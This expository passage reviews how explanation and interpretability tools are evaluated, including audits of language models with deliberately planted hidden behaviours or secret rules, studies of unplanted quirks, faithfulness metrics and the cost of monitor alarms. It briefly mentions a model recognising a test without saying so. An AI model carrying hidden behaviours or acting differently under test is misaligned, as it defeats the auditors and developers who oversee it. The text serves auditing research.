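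Much of the black-box tools' advantage came from the assistance, since without it they did no better than chat. The assisted versions tried many prompts, whereas several white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts that may never have triggered the behaviour. The results therefore don't show that activations contain less information than answers. The planting method also favoured text completion, which gained most on models that had learned from documents. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models, probably because they could reproduce documents like those they had trained on. On models that had learned from conversations and had KTO training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

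AuditBench's success rate measures only detection. Every model in the test has a planted behaviour, and the investigator is not penalised even if nine out of ten guesses are wrong. In a real audit, each wrong guess could delay a release or send a team looking for a fault that doesn't exist. A fairer score would include clean models and let the investigator report that it had found nothing.

### How planting changes the result

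Since at least 2021, when *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* appeared, researchers have questioned whether tests on deliberately faulty models carry over to real debugging. Two papers from 2026 show that the way researchers plant a fault affects how easily tools find it, though the direction of the effect differs between the papers.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small language models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted most models to show the same quirk about equally often. White-box tools still revealed quirks much better with some training methods than with others. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into one stage of the model's original training, often made the quirk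 harder to find than training added afterwards. Quirks were generally harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. AuditBench's behaviours all came from added training, so its results may overstate how well the tools would work on natural faults.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a fault can also make a tool look worse. They examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models, which kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. Retraining them with a gentler method recovered much of the loss. The logit lens's success at revealing the rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is a correlation, but it suggests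 that a tool may fail on a planted fault partly because of damage that a released model would not have.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid planting altogether. They collect odd behaviour from ordinary models and find its causes by experiment:

1. Give a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and record 30 answers to each.
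2. Have a second language model pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have it edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new answers each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a function written as `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the mistake. When the investigator renamed them `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

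The researchers turn each experiment into a test question. A language model acting as predictor reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers exclude cases in between.

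Some predictors could also use one of three white-box tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words). The table shows the predictors' AUC on 1,294 questions about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
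|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The overall result was the same with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with different settings, and after an overnight search for better instructions.

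Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier because they leave something out of place. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word in its activations when nothing in the conversation mentions it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, as the parameter names were, and the difficulty is connecting it to the result. The tools seldom made that connection. Of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly described the cause as producing the behaviour in only three. Its output also made the Opus predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, which lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

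This supports the objection to planted faults, but less strongly than it first appears, because the task changed along with the faults. AuditBench's investigator had to discover an unknown habit across all conversations, which is a global question, whereas the predictor had to explain one known behaviour in one conversation where the likely cause was visible. A direct comparison would test models with planted faults using the same questions about edits. Sparse autoencoders also gave little help to AuditBench's investigator, so the results differ less than Karvonen and colleagues suggest.

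The researchers also selected the questions, keeping behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of answers and had a clear cause that an edit could isolate. A developer doesn't need a white-box tool for such behaviours, because running the edit gives the answer, and a full investigation costs about $2. White-box tools would be most valuable where no edit can give the answer, for example when a model may have recognised that it was taking a test without mentioning it.

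Some researchers value these tools more as a source of ideas than as proof. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and the models included the right cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. The test also began with behaviour that somebody had noticed, so it does not measure whether a tool can reveal a fault that everyone has missed.

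## Proposals for judging explanations by the developer's task

Tests with planted faults measure whether an explanation leads someone to the right conclusion about a model. Most research on explanations does not measure this. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers, found that one in three relied only on convincing examples and that one in five included a study with users.

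### What the usual scores measure

The most common score measures faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. A typical test alters the features that the explanation marks as important and records how much the prediction changes. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a version that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the explanation fully matches the model's behaviour.

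Faithfulness tests can disagree, however. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives a restaurant review 0.6 points if it contains "excellent" or "superb", and another 0.4 if it contains "cheap". A review with all three words scores 1. Two explanations each name one word as the reason:

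| Explanation | Score falls if only this word stays (sufficiency, low is good) | Score falls if this word goes (comprehensiveness, high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.4 | 0 |
| "cheap" | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency favours "excellent" and comprehensiveness favours "cheap". Both results are correct, because the tests ask different questions about the model.

Other scores measure the model's behaviour only indirectly or not at all. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) describes stability, which requires similar inputs with similar predictions to have similar explanations, and compactness (or sparsity), which favours explanations that use few features. Researchers also ask users how much they trust or like an explanation. Davis, Glenski and colleagues advise against this in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020). They argue that trust should grow as people use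 a reliable system, and that a design that aims for trust directly may hide the system's weaknesses.

A high faithfulness score does not guarantee that an explanation is useful. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), participants studied images with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then tried to predict its output on new images. The study measured usefulness as their accuracy relative to that of people who had seen no explanations. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that faithfulness scores predicted usefulness poorly. On two of the three datasets the correlation was negative, and on the third, a large collection of photographs, no explanation method helped.

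### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by how closely they resemble the real use:

- Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A good baseline is how much explanations written by other people would help them.
- Human-grounded evaluation has people, often without special expertise, do a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out which change to an input would alter it.
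- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a score such as sparsity as a stand-in.

Studies of real users are expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim thought all three kinds of evaluation had a role. They considered scores most appropriate after experiments with people had shown that the scores measure something useful, but thought they could also be used for immature methods or where experiments would be unethical. They also proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and performance on the task in each cell, though few cells have been filled so far. With enough entries, researchers could look for features that tasks share, such as time pressure or the need for a global explanation, and use them to predict which methods would suit a new task.

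### Checking a claim about a whole population

Scores designed for local explanations can give meaningless results for global ones. One measure of stability compares the explanation $g(x)$ of an input with the explanations of nearby inputs $x'$:

$$\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

A global explanation is the same for every input, so it always scores 0, the best possible score, even if the explanation is nonsense. A global explanation is stable in the relevant sense if it stays the same when a developer computes it from a different sample of data.

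Faithfulness scores for local explanations also don't establish that a summary of them is accurate, because correct local explanations can add up to a misleading summary, as the signed Shapley values of the toy model did. Every heatmap in a collection could pass a faithfulness test while a summary of the collection left out the one-fifth of the images that reveal a fault.

In other ways, global explanations are easier to check than local ones. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) notes in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that nobody has the correct local explanation of an opaque model to compare against, and that anyone who could extract it would not need an explanation tool. Tests therefore rely on how the model responds to altered inputs. In one example, LIME correctly marks a bird's body as important, but the network still predicts a bird when the body is blanked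 out. The test counts this against LIME, although the network may be wrong about the altered image because it is unlike those it was trained on.

There are two older ways to check global explanations. One is to remove a feature from the whole dataset, retrain the model and see whether accuracy falls by as much as the explanation implies. Akhavan Rahnama calls this method imperfect but close to a controlled experiment. The other is to measure a surrogate model's fidelity on many inputs.

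Retraining without a feature measures what a model can learn from the remaining data, which may differ from what the released model does. For example, the invented bank's model could lose no accuracy after retraining without income, even if the released model relies on it. To check a claim about the released model, a developer has to change that model's inputs. They could edit the source tag out of 200 new photographs, for instance, and count how many predictions change.

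Researchers have tried to adapt retraining to local explanations. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, which deletes the pixels rated most important in each image and trains a new network on the results. Retraining ensures that a fall in accuracy comes from lost information and not from the altered images looking strange. But accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is gone. Each image also loses different pixels, which can create new patterns for the network to learn, so Akhavan Rahnama thinks the method is no longer a controlled experiment. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the method favours blurry heatmaps.

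### Diagnostics for narrow uses

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose treating explanation methods like a doctor's instruments. An X-ray shows a fracture and a heart monitor shows an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient. An explanation method should likewise have one well-defined use, much narrower than "debugging", and evidence that it works for that use.

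Their example is a data scientist who worries that an object detector recognises tennis rackets by the people holding them. The use is therefore to detect reliance on a second object that often appears with the first. The team proceeds in three steps:

1. Define the fault precisely. Reliance on objects that rarely appear together would be a separate problem, because there are few images on which to test it.
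2. Choose candidate methods, after checking that simpler tools are not enough. In one study of people working with AI, showing the model's confidence did about as well as dedicated explanations.
3. Train models with and without the fault. First test whether an algorithm can use the explanations to tell them apart, then whether data scientists can.

The last step combines a planted fault with the simulated user that Chen and other colleagues tested a year later. It also lets the team check whether a faithfulness score predicts success. If so, the team can use the score to rule out poor methods before the next expensive study. The weakness of the approach is that it starts from faults the team already suspects, so passing shows only that a method can find the kinds of faults the team thought to define.

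Biecek and Samek (2024) give more weight to unexpected faults in *Explain to Question not to Justify*. They separate explanations that help a customer or patient accept or challenge a decision from those that help a developer question the model. They think research has neglected the second group, and that reviewers hold it back by demanding studies with ordinary users who would never see the explanations. Even testing a radiologists' tool on inexperienced medical students could mislead. Biecek and Samek would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its intended users. They call for shared debugging benchmarks, but they also want developers to explore a model with several complementary methods, since nobody can list every fault in advance.

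A layperson's opinion is poor evidence about a developer's tool. But developers are users too, and most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study overlooked an obvious fault in plots they believed they understood. It is therefore better to test such tools on developers.

### The gain in expected utility

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn "measurable benefit" into a formula. A decision has an unknown state of the world $s$, a set of possible actions $a$ and a utility $u(a,s)$ that measures how good each outcome is. For an ideal decision-maker who sees information $V$, the expected utility is

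$$R(V)=\mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr],$$

and for one who knows only how common each state is, it is $R(\varnothing)=\max_a\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$. The value of the information is the difference, $R(V)-R(\varnothing)$. It sets a ceiling on what the information can add to the ideal decision-maker's result. The value for real people is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a_{\text{with}},s)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a_{\text{without}},s)\bigr],$$

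where the two actions are the ones people take with and without the explanation.

In Guo and colleagues' debugging example, the unknown state is the correct labels of new data, the action is the developer's choice of repaired model, and the utility is that model's accuracy on the new data. The explanation's value is therefore how much more accurate the repaired models are when developers have it.

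By the same formula, a tool can help reviewers find more faults and still not be worth using. The hypothetical reviewers in the planted-fault tests flagged 70% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones without a tool, and 80% and 30% with it. Suppose those rates held up in a larger test, 10 models in 100 are faulty, releasing a faulty model costs $100,000, and holding back a sound one costs $10,000. Holding back a faulty model adds no cost, because it needs repair anyway.

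| Policy for 100 models | Faulty models released | Sound models held back | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all | 10 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Hold back all | 0 | 90 | $900,000 |
| Follow reviewers without the tool | 3 | 9 | $390,000 |
| Follow reviewers with the tool | 2 | 27 | $470,000 |

The tool appears to save $430,000 compared with no review, but it loses $80,000 compared with the same reviewers working without it. With the tool, they catch one more fault but raise 18 more false alarms, so it saves money only if a missed fault costs more than 18 times as much as an unnecessary delay.

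Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation fully determined by the input and output doesn't help an ideal decision-maker who can already see both. They count summaries of a model's activations among such explanations, because the input determines the activations. These explanations can still help real people use information they would otherwise overlook, because people, unlike the ideal decision-maker, don't know exactly how inputs and outputs relate to the state of the world.

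Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but randomly highlighted words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have been unrelated to what the heatmaps showed, so a test of explanations should include a meaningless one as a control. In a second experiment, on judging the sentiment of product reviews, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. They added little information about the right answer to what people's unaided judgements already contained, and Guo and colleagues say their method could have predicted this before the study began.

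They also ran a small audit in which a language model, standing in for a person, had to judge whether another model had trained on toxic comments. Three items from a sparse autoencoder contained nearly all the useful information but raised accuracy by only 2 points, while five items raised it by 4. The judging model evidently left information unused, so better instructions might have helped more than a better dictionary.

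The framework only works if someone can name the possible states and assign a utility to each outcome. Guo and colleagues can handle uncertain utilities by finding the worst case over many utility functions, but a fault that nobody has imagined is harder to include.

### What 617 papers tested

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed:

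| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77% |
| Evaluates faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Formally defines the goal of the explanation | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. The sample is so small that the true rate could be from about 70% to 96%, so the exact shares are uncertain. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Still, these errors are too small to explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

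Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want to abandon automatic scores. They propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers first show that a score predicts how well people do a particular task, and only then use it as a substitute for testing people. Stability, for example, might matter to an auditor and not to someone looking for a bug. They also offer a checklist for papers:

1. Does the paper define precisely what the explanation is for?
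2. Could an experiment prove its main claim wrong?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, instead of relying on a convincing picture?
4. Does it describe a concrete use, beyond a phrase such as "helps trust"?
5. Does it test the explanation with its intended users in a realistic setting, or with a score already validated for the task?

One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see accuracy improving on agreed tests, whereas explanation research has no comparable measure of progress. Another objection is that new methods help practitioners sooner. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree, but expect agreed goals and tests to save more effort in the long run. Researchers could accept both replies and still invent new methods. Srinivas (2026) concedes in *Explainability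 Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that a good paper can miss some items on the list, as the team's own papers do. The exception is the second item, because Srinivas suggests that researchers consider removing claims that no experiment could refute.

Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether usefulness is the right standard. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge work by the decisions it makes possible, and to compare it with ordinary alternatives such as better prompts or further training. They call comparing explanation methods only with each other "grading on a curve". They cite David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful, and reply that exploratory work need not have an immediate application. Others argue that safety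 is the only goal that matters, while Orgad and colleagues also count improvements in performance. These disputes change little for a developer choosing a tool this month, because curiosity is a good reason to fund a method but not to base a release on it.

### Measures for each stage

Davis and colleagues suggest a simple experiment for most uses. All participants do the same task with the model, and a randomly chosen half also get the explanation. In one version, researchers record in advance why a classifier made certain mistakes, for example because an object was partly hidden, and count how often each group finds the reason. In another, which comes closer to a global question, participants see three datasets and judge whether training on one more of them would improve the model.

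The right measures for judging an explanation depend on the decision the developer makes at each stage. In validation, the developer decides whether to release a model, so the measures are the share of faulty models that reviewers catch and the share of sound models they wrongly flag as faulty. The consequences of each type of error determine how to combine the two rates.

In debugging, the team already knows that something is wrong and has to find the cause and fix it. Explanations should therefore be judged by how long developers take to make a repair that works on new data without creating another fault. The results should include developers who give up. If seven out of ten finish in an average of three hours and the others are still stuck after eight, the three-hour average makes the tool look better than it is. The share who have finished after two, four and eight hours is more informative.

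In monitoring, a problem continues to cause harm until someone notices and fixes it. The measures for this task are the delay before an alarm, the number of false alarms, and how often the team identifies the right cause.

| Stage | What to measure | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Faults found, sound models wrongly accused | The same review without the explanation |
| Debugging | Time to a working repair, including failed attempts | Error lists, test cases and ordinary debugging tools |
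| Monitoring | Delay, false alarms, correct diagnoses | A simple drift test with a well-chosen threshold |

### What an alarm costs

Suppose a team uses a monitor to check a model every week, and two harmful shifts occur each year, each affecting one check. The monitor detects 80% of harmful shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 50 weeks. It will raise 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 true alarms and 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false ones a year, so only 1.6/4.1, or 39%, of its alarms are real.

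One engineer can handle a model that raises about four alarms a year. A company with 200 such models gets 820 alarms a year, or about 16 a week, and 500 of the 820 are false. Investigating them all at four hours each takes 3,280 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees. The monitors still miss 80 of the 400 harmful shifts.

An explanation could help the team decide which alarms to ignore. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to read and leads the team to dismiss 60% of the false alarms, but also 5% of the real ones. The team could instead raise the alarm threshold until only 2% of quiet weeks trigger a false alarm. If the monitor's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in quiet and harmful weeks, detection would fall to about 67%.

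| Option for 200 models | False alarms to investigate | Harmful shifts caught | Harmful shifts missed | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 500 | 320 | 80 | 3,280 |
| Higher threshold | 200 | 267 | 133 | 1,868 |
| Original monitor with explanations | 200 | 304 | 96 | 2,221 |

Compared with the original monitor, the explanations save 1,059 hours but miss 16 more shifts, so they are better if catching a shift is worth less than about 66 hours of work. Compared with the higher threshold, they take 353 more hours but catch 37 more shifts, so they are better if catching a shift is worth more than about 10 hours. The explanations are therefore the best of the three options only between those figures, and accounting for the computation they require narrows this range further.

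Explanations can also shorten the repair after a real alarm if they point to the right cause. If a correct diagnosis saves two days and a wrong one wastes three, the explanation has to be right in more than 60% of cases to save time on average.

A company with this many alarms could measure all of these quantities itself. It could attach explanations to a random half of the alarms for a year and compare the hours spent, the diagnoses and the time to repair. It would also have to investigate a sample of the dismissed alarms, because otherwise it would never learn which were real.
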